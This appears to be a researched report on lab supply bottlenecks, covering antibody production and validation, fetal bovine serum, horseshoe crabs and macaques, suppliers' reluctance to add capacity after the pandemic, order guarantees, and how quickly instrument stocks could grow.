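A supplier can also struggle to deliver without any jump in demand or shortage of materials. The American company Electron Microscopy Sciences (EMS) sells the chemicals, sample grids and small tools that microscopists use every day. By February 2026, it was struggling to ship orders after changes to its warehouse operation, according to *Electron Microscopy Sciences (EMS)* (2026), a notice from the Australian reseller ProSciTech.

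The notice was still up in August. By then EMS had a large backlog, and neither company could give a reliable delivery date for many products, which might arrive weeks or several months after the order. Shipments kept coming, but ProSciTech often had little warning of what they would contain. It filled orders on a first come, first served basis and advised customers with deadlines to ask about alternatives before buying.

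## Why are antibodies and other biological materials hard to supply in quantity?

Antibodies are among the most common reagents in biology. They are proteins that the immune system makes, and each one sticks to a particular target. Researchers attach a dye or an enzyme to an antibody, often by way of a second antibody, to see where a protein is or how much of it a sample contains. Making more of an antibody is fairly easy once its gene sequence is known. But many antibodies on sale don't work properly, and making more of those doesn't help. Some other biological materials still come from animals, so their supply depends on farming, fishing or trade policy.

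### Three ways to make an antibody

In the oldest method, a company injects an animal, often a rabbit, with the target protein and later collects its blood. The blood contains a mixture of antibodies, so biologists call the product polyclonal. *The role of microsporidian polar tube protein 4 (PTP4)* describes one supplier's standard 112-day rabbit protocol. When the blood runs out, the company has to immunise another animal, which will produce a somewhat different mixture.

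In the second method, researchers immunise a mouse, take antibody-making cells from its spleen and fuse them with cancer cells. This produces a hybridoma, a cell line that keeps dividing and makes a single antibody, called a monoclonal. In *A broadly cross-reactive monoclonal antibody against hepatitis E virus capsid antigen*, immunisation alone took 12 weeks, and the team then had to separate and test the fused cells. A hybridoma can supply an antibody for decades, but *Antibody validation for Western blot* reports that some lines are unstable or drift genetically, which can spoil the product.

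The third method needs only the antibody's gene sequence. A laboratory puts the genes into cells, which then make a "recombinant" antibody. DeLuca, Mick and colleagues (2021), in *Generation and diversification of recombinant monoclonal antibodies*, did this with an antibody they had bought. They sent 100 micrograms of it to a sequencing company, put the genes into human cells and collected the new antibody five days later. Each of their 14 antibodies and fragments yielded 0.1 to 2.0 milligrams from 30 millilitres of culture.

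| Method | Time to a first batch | Typical yield | Is the next batch the same? | How to make more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's blood | About 4 months | Hundreds of milligrams per rabbit, most of it not aimed at the target | No | Immunise more animals |
| Hybridoma | Several months | Roughly 10–100 mg per litre | Usually | Grow more cells |
| Known gene sequence | 5 days once the genes are in the cells | 3–67 mg per litre in DeLuca's cultures | Yes | Grow more cells |

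These yields are small, but staining cells takes very little antibody. DeLuca and colleagues used one of their antibodies at 1.5 micrograms per millilitre. A single small culture gave 1.1 milligrams, enough for about 730 millilitres of staining solution, or some 7,000 wells at 0.1 millilitres each. A million wells would take about four litres of culture. Some other uses need far more antibody per sample, but a manufacturer could easily meet even a tenfold rise in demand for a good recombinant antibody.

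Researchers still have to find the antibody's sequence. They can read it from a hybridoma or use phage display, which needs no animal. In phage display, they build a library of billions of antibody variants, each on the surface of a virus that infects bacteria, and wash the library over the target. The variants that stick are the candidates. The Joint Research Centre's *EURL ECVAM Recommendation on Non-Animal-Derived Antibodies* (2020) puts this selection at a few weeks, compared with several months for an animal-derived monoclonal, though building the library can take up to a couple of years.

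On those grounds, the European Union's laboratory for alternatives to animal testing recommended in 2020 that animals no longer be used to make antibodies, but the market was far from ready. In May 2021, about 62% of the 3.4 million research antibodies in one online catalogue were polyclonal, 30% were conventional monoclonals and 8% were recombinant, according to *Accelerating the replacement of animal-derived antibodies* (Eyre, 2024). Only eight products were labelled as non-animal-derived.

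The two sources disagree about how easily that could change. The Joint Research Centre says a trained laboratory needs only standard equipment. Eyre, reporting on a 2023 workshop whose participants mostly favoured the change, says that building libraries takes specialised laboratories and that capacity is "far from sufficient" to replace all research antibodies. Critics cited by the European national committees on animal research also doubted that the technology would work at a global scale. Eyre's view seems more realistic for the next few years, because replacing a million or more polyclonals means finding and testing new sequences, which cheap cell culture doesn't speed up.

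### Plenty of antibodies, too few that work

A shortage of antibodies is harder to see than a shortage of pipette tips, because the catalogues are full. About 1.6 million commercial antibodies cover around 96% of human proteins, according to *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance* (Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). The paper comes from YCharOS, a project in which academic laboratories test antibodies that manufacturers donate.

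The team tested 614 antibodies against 65 proteins, most of them linked to brain diseases. For each protein, it used a cell line that makes the protein and a "knockout" version of the same line, in which gene editing had disabled the protein's gene. A good antibody gives a signal only in the cells that make the protein. If the signal also appears in the knockout cells, the antibody must be binding to something else.

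Every antibody went through western blotting, which separates a sample's proteins by size, and immunoprecipitation, which pulls the target protein out of a mixture. All antibodies except those for secreted proteins also went through immunofluorescence, which shows where in the cell the target is. The percentages below are the shares of antibodies that worked.

| Type | Number tested | Western blot | Immunoprecipitation | Immunofluorescence |
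|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyclonal | 258 | 27% | 39% | 22% |
| Monoclonal (hybridoma) | 165 | 41% | 32% | 31% |
| Recombinant | 191 | 67% | 54% | 48% |

The recombinant antibodies did best in all three uses. Their production method may not be the only reason, since they are newer products and their makers may have tested them more carefully before selling them. The manufacturers also chose which antibodies to send, so the sample isn't random.

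Buyers could live with a high failure rate if every protein had at least one good antibody, and the catalogue seems big enough for that. The project received nine or ten antibodies per protein on average. If each has a chance p of working, independently of the others, then:

chance that at least one of n antibodies works = 1 − (1 − p)^n

About a third of the antibodies worked in immunofluorescence, and only about 60% of the proteins had one that worked. If failures were independent, testing nine antibodies for a protein would give a 97% chance of finding one that works. Failures therefore evidently cluster on certain proteins, either because those proteins are hard to target or because companies have copied each other's approach. A laboratory studying one of these proteins can buy every antibody on the market for it and still have nothing usable.

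Antibodies that don't work also use up other supplies. In *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples*, Biddle, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found published research using 35 of the 97 antibodies that had failed every YCharOS test. Of 760 papers, 640 gave no evidence that the antibody worked, and the studies they reported had used at least 8,064 animal samples and 4,424 human tissue samples. Some of those researchers may have checked their antibodies without reporting it, and an antibody that fails in one cell line can occasionally work in another tissue. But in a survey by the same team, 72% of researchers said they had used at least one recommended validation method, while only 16% of the papers showed any.

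An AI system that chooses reagents from the literature could easily repeat these mistakes, since many people may have used a much-cited antibody without checking it.

In response to the 2023 results, manufacturers withdrew 73 of the 409 antibodies whose results had conflicted with their recommendations, and changed the recommendations for another 153. This shrank the catalogue but probably increased the supply of useful antibodies, because fewer buyers would choose one that didn't work.

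The newest western blot results may be no better than those from 2023. *A validated antibody toolbox for ALS research* (Ayoubi, MacDougall and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 antibodies against 33 proteins linked to the disease ALS. In western blots, 80% detected their target, but that figure appears to include antibodies that also bind other proteins. Counted the same way, the 2023 figure for antibodies recommended for western blots was 79%. In the other two uses tested in 2026, 44% and 46% worked.

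The ALS project had better coverage, finding at least one good monoclonal or recombinant antibody for 32 of the 33 proteins in western blots, 23 in immunoprecipitation and 20 in immunofluorescence. For six proteins poorly covered by commercial antibodies, a partner organisation used phage display to make new recombinant antibody fragments. For one of these proteins, profilin-1, the new fragment was the only one of 16 antibodies that could pull the protein out of a mixture.

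### Who pays for testing?

According to the 2023 paper, testing the antibodies for one protein costs about $25,000. Most antibody products bring in less than $5,000 in total sales, so a company that tested each of its slow sellers this thoroughly would lose money on them. Sharing the work makes more sense, because one set of knockout cells can be used to test every company's antibodies for that protein at once.

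Covering the 20,000 or so human proteins at $25,000 each would cost $500 million. The paper's estimate for a large, industrialised programme is $50 million, not counting the antibodies and the knockout cells. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal that puts the total at about $100 million. All three figures are below the roughly $1 billion that bad antibodies are thought to waste every year, though that estimate is loose.

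Antibody testing has been slow so far. Only Good Antibodies, a University of Leicester group that publishes the YCharOS results in a searchable database, lists 1,617 antibodies for 155 genes, less than 1% of human genes. About 90 proteins have been added since the 2023 paper, or 30 a year, and at that pace the rest would take more than six centuries. Four laboratories do the testing, so the pace is limited more by funding than by technology.

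*YCharOS open antibody characterisation data* advises researchers to repeat the knockout test in their own cells if they can, because even an antibody that has passed may behave differently under another protocol.

### When Santa Cruz Biotechnology stopped using goats and rabbits

In 2016 the market lost much of the catalogue of Santa Cruz Biotechnology, one of the world's largest sellers of research antibodies, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biotech firm to pay $3.5M fine to settle animal-abuse case*. US inspectors had for years accused the company of mistreating the goats and rabbits whose blood it used. That May it settled with the Department of Agriculture, agreeing to pay a record $3.5 million fine without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

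Santa Cruz Biotechnology's settlement with the US Department of Agriculture required it to stop producing antibodies from species that the department regulates, according to Speaking of Research's *Santa Cruz Biotechnology and the USDA* (2016). These species include goats and rabbits but not laboratory mice, and the company continued to sell mouse monoclonals. BuzzFeed News' *Santa Cruz Biotech Loses License, Fined Record $3.5 Million* had reported that the deal would put the company out of the antibody business. Santa Cruz had to stop producing antibodies from the regulated species by 31 May but kept its dealer's licence until 31 December so that it could sell its remaining stock.

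Customers therefore had about seven months to prepare. The University of California, Los Angeles, had bought $360,000 worth of antibodies from Santa Cruz in 2016 (Song, *Antibody supplier for UCLA to stop selling under USDA agreement*, in the student newspaper). The university began looking for replacements among its around 20 other suppliers. There seems to be no public count of the projects that the closure delayed.

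A rival could have immunised new rabbits within the seven months, but their antibodies would have differed from the originals. A laboratory halfway through a study had to buy up the old stock or validate a substitute and hope that the two sets of results matched. *A toolbox of IgG subclass-switched recombinant monoclonal antibodies for enhanced multiplex immunolabeling* calls polyclonals a "finite resource" for this reason. If Santa Cruz's antibodies had been recombinant, with published sequences, another company could have made identical copies within weeks.

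### Fetal bovine serum

Many animal cells grow in a dish only if the liquid around them contains serum, the part of blood left after the cells and clotting agents are gone. Laboratories prefer serum from unborn calves, which is rich in growth factors and low in antibodies. When slaughterhouse workers find that a cow is pregnant, they have 30 minutes to drain the blood from the fetus's heart.

Fetal bovine serum is a by-product, like helium and acetonitrile, so its supply depends on how many pregnant cows farmers happen to send for slaughter. *Production, pricing, and incentives in the fetal bovine serum market* (Jungbluth, Brorsen and Peel, 2026) cites published estimates of world output ranging from 500,000 to 800,000 litres a year. At the paper's figure of 0.4 litres per fetus, that takes 1.25 to 2 million fetuses.

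In January 2024 Thermo Fisher charged American customers about $980 to $1,790 a litre for fetal bovine serum, depending on grade. Slaughterhouses got around $140 a litre for the raw fetal blood, a little over half of which becomes serum. Jungbluth and colleagues calculate that a cow carrying a nearly full-term calf could earn a slaughterhouse an extra $908. Yet at auction, a cow in the last third of pregnancy fetched only about $56 more than one in the first third.

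They call this a market failure and blame public opinion more than economics. The four industry managers they interviewed said no big meat company would want a reputation for encouraging farmers to slaughter pregnant cows. Four people is a small sample, but they represent a concentrated industry. The $908 overstates the usual incentive, because an average fetus gives only 0.73 litres of blood, worth about $100, and most farmers would earn more by letting the calf be born.

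The supply of foetal bovine serum, which comes from the foetuses of slaughtered pregnant cows, is probably falling. Calves fetch high prices, so farmers keep pregnant cows until they give birth. Dairies also use sexed semen to control which calves they get, which is likely to reduce the number of pregnant cows they cull. Demand is growing by 5–7% a year, according to *Exploring ethical, sustainable and effective foetal bovine serum alternatives*.

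Substitutes have replaced serum for only some uses. Manufacturers of antibody drugs mostly grow their cells in serum-free liquids, and laboratories that make recombinant antibodies can do the same. But nobody knows exactly what serum contains, so there is no single recipe to copy. A liquid that suits one cell type may lack nutrients that another needs, so a laboratory that works with twenty cell types may have to test and use several different liquids. A new laboratory could choose cells that grow without serum from the start, which is much easier than converting old experiments.

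### Horseshoe crabs and monkeys

Drug makers have to check injections for endotoxin, a bacterial residue that causes fever. The standard test uses an extract of horseshoe crab blood, which clots when endotoxin is present. On the American Atlantic coast, companies catch around a million wild crabs a year, take some of their blood and return most of them to the sea. Fisheries managers assume that about 15% of the bled crabs die. The size of the catch determines the supply of extract, and farming would be a slow way to increase it because crabs take roughly ten years to mature.

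Crab blood has a good substitute, because factories can make its key clotting protein, factor C, from a cloned gene. European drug standards have accepted tests using this recombinant protein since 2021, and American standards since May 2025. Companies are still slow to switch tests for older drugs because they have to show regulators that the new test gives equivalent results. Research laboratories checking their own reagents don't need this approval, so the supply of crab blood needn't limit them.

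Monkeys are much harder to replace. Drug companies use long-tailed macaques to test the safety of medicines, especially antibody drugs, which often don't bind to their targets in mice. China supplied about 60% of the monkeys that the United States imported in 2019, then stopped exporting them early in 2020. Importers turned to Cambodia, but in November 2022 American prosecutors charged Cambodian officials with passing off wild-caught monkeys as captive-bred, and large buyers suspended shipments from Cambodia. Prices rose from a few thousand dollars per animal to a peak of more than $20,000.

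Breeders can't expand macaque colonies quickly because the animals reproduce slowly. A female usually has one infant at a time and first gives birth at about four. If a breeder keeps a newborn female to enlarge the colony, her first offspring won't be old enough for most studies until about seven years later. Capturing wild adults is faster, but the trade rules are meant to prevent it.

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and use computer models and lab-grown human cells instead. This may reduce the number of monkeys used per drug, but total demand for monkeys could rise if AI greatly increases the number of candidate drugs. Vaccine and brain research also have fewer alternatives to monkeys.

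### Can computers design the missing antibodies?

Antibody discovery used to require an animal or a library of billions of variants. AI programs can now design a binding protein from the target's structure, so a laboratory has to make only a handful of candidates. BindCraft, a free program described in *Nature* in August 2025, designs small binding proteins that aren't antibodies. On average, 46% of the designs its developers tested bound their target. Chai-2, which the American start-up Chai Discovery announced in June 2025, designs antibodies. For half of the 52 targets tested, at least one of its 20 or fewer designs bound the target.

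These results make the search for a binder far quicker. Because the sequence is known from the start, designed binders also avoid the supply problem of polyclonals, but they may not make good reagents. Eyre notes that computer design relies on structural information about the target, which is not available for some proteins. Most tests so far have measured binding to a purified protein, whereas a research antibody has to pick out its target among thousands of other proteins in a cell. A binder designed for a folded protein may also fail in a western blot, which usually unfolds the proteins first.

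DNA synthesis doesn't look like the next bottleneck. At $50 a gene, ordering 20 designs for each of 20,000 human proteins would cost $20 million, well below the $50–100 million estimated for validation. Production is also manageable if the laboratory tests small amounts first. The 400,000 designs would need 12,000 litres in DeLuca's 30-millilitre cultures, but would fit on about 4,200 plates of 96 wells each.

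Validation would therefore become the main limit, and much of the difficulty is in obtaining knockout cells. Ayoubi and colleagues named the lack of suitable knockout lines as one of the main barriers to producing good antibodies on a large scale. For the ALS project they could get 21 lines from companies but had to engineer 12 more, and one protein was essential to the cell, so they could only reduce its level. Once a laboratory has made a knockout line, however, it can use the line to test every later antibody for that protein, whether the antibody comes from a rabbit, a phage library or computational design.

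## Why do suppliers hesitate to add capacity, and what persuades them?

A company that expands during a shortage risks a fall in demand before the new plant has paid for itself. This happened to some laboratory suppliers after the pandemic, so they have reason to be careful about AI-driven demand now.

Suppose a plant costs $100 million and earns $20 million a year after running costs. If demand lasts, the plant earns this for ten years, or $200 million in total, and the company gains $100 million. If demand disappears after two years, the plant earns only $40 million and the company loses $60 million. Let p be the chance that demand lasts. Ignoring discounting, which counts later income as worth less than income today, the company breaks even on average when:

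200p + 40(1 − p) = 100, so p = 0.375

The plant is therefore worth building only if the chance of lasting demand is at least 37.5%. A buyer can change this by guaranteeing the company $20 million a year for five years. The plant then earns at least $100 million, so the company can't lose money, and it still gains $100 million if demand lasts.

Real companies are harder to persuade because they could invest the money elsewhere. If a company wants a 10% yearly return, the required chance rises to about 74%, and the guarantee has to last more than seven years to rule out a loss.

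A supplier with few rivals also loses little by waiting, because its customers queue and it still gets most of their orders. The delay mostly hurts the laboratories, but the supplier would lose money on an idle plant, so it may sensibly build less than its customers would like. A supplier with strong rivals has more reason to expand quickly.

### The fall in orders after the pandemic

Laboratories and drug companies built up stocks during the pandemic and ran them down afterwards. Running down stocks makes orders fall even if customers use as much as before. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 boxes of filters a month and normally keeps 100 in reserve. During a shortage it builds the reserve up to 400 over a year, so it orders 125 boxes a month. Once deliveries are reliable again, it runs the reserve back down to 100 over a year and orders only 75 a month. Orders have fallen by 40%, which leaves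 that share of a plant sized for the peak idle.

Sartorius, a German company, sells laboratory instruments and disposable equipment for making biological drugs. Its sales fell by 16.6% in 2023, excluding currency changes, to €3.40 billion, and its new orders fell by 21.5% to €3.07 billion, according to analytica-world's *Sartorius expects profitable growth in 2024*. The company blamed the end of pandemic demand and customers who took longer than expected to run down their stocks. Excluding its pandemic-related business, sales still fell by about 12%.

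The reported percentages imply sales of about €4.18 billion and orders of about €4.01 billion in 2022, so orders were already below sales before sales began to fall.

Sartorius's profit fell faster than its sales in the first nine months of 2023. RTTNews' *Sartorius 9-month Preliminary Sales Revenue Down 18%; Cuts FY23 Outlook* (2023) reported that earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell to €733 million from €1.05 billion. Sales fell by about €560 million, so the company lost roughly 57 cents of profit for each euro of lost sales. A company can buy fewer materials when orders fall, but it still has to pay for its buildings and most of its staff.

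Sartorius's sales were about 2.3 times their 2019 level in 2022 and still almost 1.9 times that level in 2023 (Sartorius, 2024). Much of the capacity it had added was therefore still useful, and only the part needed for the peak was at risk of standing idle.

There seem to be no public figures for how much capacity suppliers left unused. Evidence on job cuts is also limited. The *Sartorius AG 2023 Annual Report with Sustainability Disclosures* reports a workforce of 14,614 after an adjustment that year. By the end of 2025 it had fallen to 14,042, even though Sartorius had since bought a tissue-engineering firm. Some employees may have left by choice, so the difference isn't a count of layoffs.

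Other large suppliers had the same problem. Merck KGaA, a German science and technology group, reported "persistent inventory destocking" by important customers in 2023, along with the expected fall in pandemic demand (Merck KGaA). Agilent's revenue also fell that year.

A company with a broad business can absorb a fall in demand for some of its products. Thermo Fisher (2020) reported $2.0 billion of COVID-related revenue in the third quarter of 2020, nearly a quarter of its total. Two years later, Thermo Fisher (2022) reported $0.44 billion from COVID testing, a narrower measure. Yet its total quarterly revenue had risen from $8.52 billion to $10.68 billion, partly because it had bought PPD, a company that runs clinical trials. A smaller supplier with a single product has no other business to make up for lost orders.

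Not every supplier stopped investing. Quartr's *Sartorius (SRT) Q3 2024 earnings summary* describes a savings programme worth over €100 million, but Sartorius still planned to spend about 12% of its 2024 sales on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets. It spent a similar share in 2025. A company that expects demand to grow in the long term can keep building through a slump, particularly if it started some of the projects before orders fell.

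### Drug companies buy while universities wait

By January 2026 most customers had used up their extra stocks. In *The lab equipment recovery is K-shaped*, Buntz (2026) described a recovery in which one group improves while another declines. Agilent's sales to drug companies rose 12% in the quarter it reported in November 2025, while its sales to universities and government laboratories fell 10%. Chipmakers, battery researchers and laboratories that test for long-lasting pollutants were also buying instruments.

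Demand for consumables was also stronger than demand for equipment. A drug maker uses up filters with every batch but can put off buying a new machine. In the third quarter of 2025, Danaher's sales of equipment for making biological drugs fell by a high-teens percentage as customers waited for clearer government policy, according to VectorShift. Consumables for making these drugs led the company's growth. Danaher's *DHR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) puts the whole company's growth at 3%, excluding acquisitions and currency changes.

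Universities were waiting partly because of a policy that never took effect. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, said it would cap payments for overheads such as buildings and administration at 15% of direct research costs. Many research universities had negotiated rates of 50% or more. On $1 million of direct costs, a university with a 50% rate would receive $150,000 instead of $500,000. A court blocked the cap that month, and an appeals court upheld the block in January 2026. Buntz reports that universities still looked more closely at purchases that might once have been routine, such as a new mass spectrometer for a shared facility.

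The government had also proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40%, to $27.5 billion, but Congress was reluctant and the Senate proposed a small increase. Thermo Fisher expected weaker academic and government sales to cost it $300 million in 2025, according to a City University of New York report. That is less than 1% of its revenue, because these customers make up only about 15% of its sales. A similar decline would matter more to a maker of specialised research instruments that sells mostly to universities.

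Conditions improved during 2026. Thermo Fisher's academic and government revenue still fell by a low single-digit percentage in the first quarter, but its chief executive said money had begun to flow more freely after Congress passed the federal budget in late January (Henderson). In the third quarter, the company's total revenue rose 9% to $12.14 billion and its share price reached a record (Chinese news service 财联社, *又一AI医药“卖水人”股价新高*, 2026). Acquisitions contributed to the growth (24/7 Wall St., *Thermo Fisher Scientific Q3 2026*, 2026). Morningstar's *TMO*, however, expects customers' budgets to recover gradually but stay tight throughout 2026.

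Part of this growth may not reflect greater use of supplies. In the filter example, the laboratory's orders rise from 75 boxes a month to 100 when it stops running down its reserve. The supplier sees a 33% increase, but the laboratory uses the same number of filters as before. A supplier that expanded because of that increase would repeat the mistake of 2021.

### Is there spare capacity now?

A supplier whose orders have fallen may be able to respond quickly to new ones. If output has dropped by a share d and the plant is unchanged, returning to the old level means an increase of:

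d / (1 − d)

If output fell by 18%, roughly the drop Danaher reported for its equipment, it could then rise by 22% before passing its earlier level. This is only a rough guide, because Danaher's figure measures sales for one quarter, not machines built.

Sartorius's sales support a similar estimate over a longer period. They were €1.81 billion in the first half of 2026 (Sartorius (2026)) and €926 million in the third quarter (*Sartorius AG* (2026)). At that pace, they would total about €3.65 billion for the year and would have to rise 14% to match 2022. Prices have risen, so the gap in physical output is probably wider. The company has also kept adding production capacity.

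But Sartorius already needs more people to fill its current orders. It added 237 employees in the first half of 2026, mainly in production, so it probably doesn't have spare workers to run any idle machines. About 80% of its sales are for making drugs, and spare capacity for large sterile bags doesn't increase the supply of laboratory instruments such as microscopes.

Equipment suppliers may have more spare capacity than consumables suppliers. Sartorius's consumables sales grew well in the first quarter of 2026, while its equipment and instrument sales remained weak (Sartorius (2026)). Its equipment sales grew only slightly over the first half of the year.

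Even so, spare capacity varies among suppliers. Agilent and Bruker have both had strong orders, so neither obviously has idle production lines. Spare assembly capacity also helps little while an instrument maker waits for chips or vacuum pumps. A first increase of 10–20% within months seems plausible for many common products, but there is little reason to expect it for goods with one or two makers.

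### Orders that run for years

Long-term orders reduce the risk of expanding. In January 2026, Bruker (2026) announced agreements to supply superconducting wire to two companies that make hospital scanners. The agreements are worth about $500 million in total, and one runs for up to seven years. Spread evenly over seven years, the total would be roughly $70 million a year.

It is less clear that the agreements will pay for new capacity. Bruker describes the $500 million as expected revenue, so the customers may not have promised to buy that much. The agreements expand earlier ones, and Bruker didn't announce a new plant with them. They do make it safer for Bruker to keep its wire-making staff and equipment. This also benefits NMR, because Bruker's NMR magnets need the same kind of wire as scanners.

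Fusion companies have had a larger effect on REBCO tape, whose makers expanded roughly tenfold after large orders for experimental reactors. Elsewhere in the fusion industry, buyers and suppliers have often waited for each other. *Fusion supply chain ramps up but challenges remain* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade group. Fusion companies need suppliers to expand over the next decade but don't have enough money to give them long-term confidence. The 25 companies surveyed, about half the world's private fusion companies, spent $538 million with suppliers in 2025 and expected to spend $681 million in 2026.

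That is about $22 million per company in 2025, spread over many kinds of parts, which means few of their orders could support a $100 million plant. Fusion companies also order in small batches and compete for precision engineering with aerospace and car makers, which can commit to larger orders over longer periods. Laboratories have the same disadvantage when they buy specialised parts.

The survey also found that three-quarters of suppliers had invested in fusion capacity during the past year, in amounts from $30,000 to $65 million. Yet only a quarter of the fusion companies had seen existing suppliers successfully scale up to meet their needs. Many of the investments may be too small or too recent to have increased output. About three-quarters of suppliers consider fusion a medium-risk business, which suggests they are willing to invest before they have a full guarantee.

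### Have AI companies made such commitments?

The large AI companies could afford to guarantee orders, but there seems to be no public record of one doing so for an instrument maker. Their partnerships with instrument makers mainly concern software.

The best-known collaboration is between Thermo Fisher and OpenAI. Thermo Fisher (2025) said the collaboration would improve the speed and success of drug development. The company planned to put OpenAI's models into its products and operations, starting with its clinical trials business, and to give its staff ChatGPT. It also hoped to identify sooner which drugs were likely to fail, so that customers could spend their money on better ones. It gave no target or date for any of these improvements.

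OpenAI's collaboration with Thermo Fisher may help drug development, but nothing in the announcement would directly increase the supply of instruments. OpenAI didn't order any, and Thermo Fisher didn't commit to new production capacity. Thermo Fisher appears to be the customer, since it uses OpenAI's software. Its strong sales a year later don't show that the collaboration worked, because drug companies were spending more anyway and acquisitions added revenue.

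Other partnerships are similar. Thermo Fisher's *AI* describes work with the chip company NVIDIA to add AI to instruments and connect laboratories to AI software. In June 2026 Agilent announced that OpenAI and Boston Consulting Group would help it use AI in its products, operations and customers' workflows. Danaher's chief executive said its partnership with NVIDIA would help researchers "move faster" (Robinson (2026), in *Danaher and NVIDIA Partner to Accelerate Autonomous Science*). In November Danaher announced a partnership with Microsoft on software agents that read experimental results and direct instruments (EconoTimes' *Danaher Partners With Microsoft on AI-Connected Laboratory Instruments* (2026)). Danaher plans the first commercial application this year and more instruments that work with these agents in 2027.

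This software can help laboratories get more from the instruments they own. Thermo Fisher's managers say AI has cut some manual set-up time on its newest cryo-electron microscopes by about 90%, according to 财联社. AI may also increase demand. Revvity, an American maker of reagents and instruments, expects it to raise sales of both (*Earnings call transcript* (2025)). Without firm orders, though, suppliers have to guess how much of that demand will last.

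A supplier would value an order from a young AI laboratory less than the same order from a scanner maker, because the laboratory might not survive five years. The laboratory could make its promise to buy more credible by paying part of the price in advance.

### Who pays if the demand never comes?

Governments can give guarantees too, but the public may then pay for plants that nobody needs. Thermo Fisher's government-funded pipette-tip plant in North Carolina, for example, opened too late for the rush for COVID tests.

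The opening example strengthens this objection. Without discounting, a guarantee changes the company's decision only if the chance of lasting demand is below 37.5%, so the government will have to pay more often than not. Suppose the chance is 30%. If demand disappears after two years, the government pays $20 million a year for the next three years, or $60 million in total. Its expected cost is 70% of that, or $42 million.

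One reply is that a guarantee works like insurance, which can be worth buying even if it usually pays for nothing useful. The guarantee is worthwhile if the plant would benefit laboratories enough when demand does last. Here that benefit would have to be at least $140 million above what they pay for the goods, since 30% of $140 million is $42 million. That is a large benefit for one product to provide, though a shortage that stopped many laboratories at once could cost more.

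The government can also promise less. In the same example, a single payment of about $17 million if demand disappears lets the company break even on average. The government's average cost falls to $12 million, and the benefit to laboratories needs to be only $40 million. The company might still refuse, because it would lose $43 million if demand disappeared.

Companies that want a 10% return need a 74% chance that demand will last, so they may also hesitate when it probably will. In those cases a guarantee could get a plant built and usually cost the public nothing.

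The public's financial risk from a government guarantee also depends on what else the plant can make. A plant that makes common pipette tips can supply ordinary research after an emergency, and could make other sizes with new moulds. A plant that makes a material for one large customer may have no other use, so the government has more reason to ask that customer to share the cost of the guarantee.

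## How quickly could supply grow if the number of laboratories doubled or rose tenfold?

Even with guaranteed orders, most instrument makers would probably need two to four years to double their yearly output. The number of instruments in laboratories would take longer to double, because each year's output is small compared with what is already in use. Extra swabs and sample tubes could arrive within months, but the supply of helium and fetal bovine serum might hardly grow. Advanced AI could shorten many of these times, but forecasters disagree about how much and how soon.

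### Why the number of instruments lags behind output

The installed base is all the instruments of one kind in use at a given time. New deliveries add to it and retirements reduce it. If S is the number in use, P the yearly output and δ the share retired each year, then:

dS/dt = P − δS

Suppose laboratories have 100 instruments, makers deliver 10 a year and laboratories retire a tenth of their instruments each year. The total stays at 100. If output changes to a new level P and stays there, the number in use after t years is:

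S = P/δ + (100 − P/δ) × e^(−δt)

If output doubles to 20 a year, the number in use reaches 150 after 6.9 years. Growth then slows as the number approaches 200, because retirements rise with the number in use. If output rises tenfold to 100 a year, the number in use reaches 200 after 1.2 years and 500 after 5.9 years.

The formula slightly underestimates growth because it applies the same retirement rate to new instruments as to old ones. If every instrument lasted exactly ten years, as in the earlier example of cryo-electron microscopes, doubling output would bring the total to 150 after five years and 200 after ten.

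Both versions assume that output rises immediately. If makers need three years to build a plant and deliver nothing extra until it opens, the total takes 9.9 years to reach 150 instead of 6.9. If output climbs steadily over those three years, the total takes about 8.5 years.

Doubling the number of instruments quickly would require much more than doubling output. To go from 100 instruments to 200 in five years, makers would have to deliver 35 a year, including replacements. After that, they would need to deliver only 20 a year to maintain the total, so more than 40% of their capacity would stand idle. Suppliers who remember the slump after the pandemic would take this into account when deciding whether to expand.

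Laboratories can also keep old instruments longer. If they halve the share they retire each year, from 10% to 5%, the total number of instruments rises from 100 to 150 in 13.9 years without any increase in output. If output also doubles, this takes 3.6 years. Keeping instruments longer requires enough spare parts and service engineers, and is more difficult if machines run day and night. If harder use doubled the share retired to 20%, doubling output would only keep the total at 100, although each instrument would do more work while it lasted.

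Laboratories use up consumables and reagents rather than accumulating them, so if the number of laboratories doubles, suppliers have to double output straight away.

### What past growth suggests for each good

The table below collects the cases described so far. The last two columns are inferences from those cases, not published figures. They assume firm orders lasting several years and today's manufacturing methods, with no help from more advanced AI.

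| Good | What probably runs short first | Fastest growth on record | Time to double output | Time to raise output tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swabs and sample tubes | Machines and workers | Sevenfold or more in about a year | 2–6 months | 1–2 years |
| Recombinant antibodies with a known sequence | Very little | No industry figure, but a batch takes days | Weeks to months | Under a year |
| REBCO tape | Deposition machines and lasers | Tenfold in two years, at one maker | 1–2 years | 3–6 years |
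| Pipette tips | Moulds and moulding lines | Doubled within 2020, at one maker | 1–2 years | 4–8 years |
| Mass spectrometers | Chips, then vacuum pumps | 26% in a year, by value | 2–3 years | 6–10 years |
| Cryo-electron microscopes | Trained assemblers, filters and precision parts | About 40% in a year, by value, for all electron microscopes around Brno | 2–4 years | 7–12 years |
| Highest-field NMR magnets | Long pieces of flawless tape, and specialist staff | From about two a year to four or five | 2–4 years | 8–15 years |
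| Macaques | Breeding females | None found | 6–10 years | 20 years or more |
| Helium | Gas plants and shipping | About 1% in three years, during a shortage | Over 10 years | No realistic date |
| Fetal bovine serum | Pregnant cows sent to slaughter | None, and supply is probably falling | Unlikely at all | Unlikely at all |

The ranges for instruments start from compound growth. Output that grows by 40% a year doubles in about two years and rises tenfold in just under seven. At 26% a year, doubling takes three years and a tenfold rise takes ten. These growth rates come from sales figures, which include price rises and delayed deliveries, so physical output grew more slowly. But nobody was trying to multiply production, and a maker with guaranteed orders would try harder.

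The tenfold column is less certain than the doubling column. A maker can often double its output with extra shifts and one new plant, but growing tenfold also requires its suppliers, and their suppliers, to build plants. REBCO makers grew tenfold partly because they started from very low output. Another tenfold increase from today's level would require each of the two largest makers to produce more than 10,000 km of tape a year.

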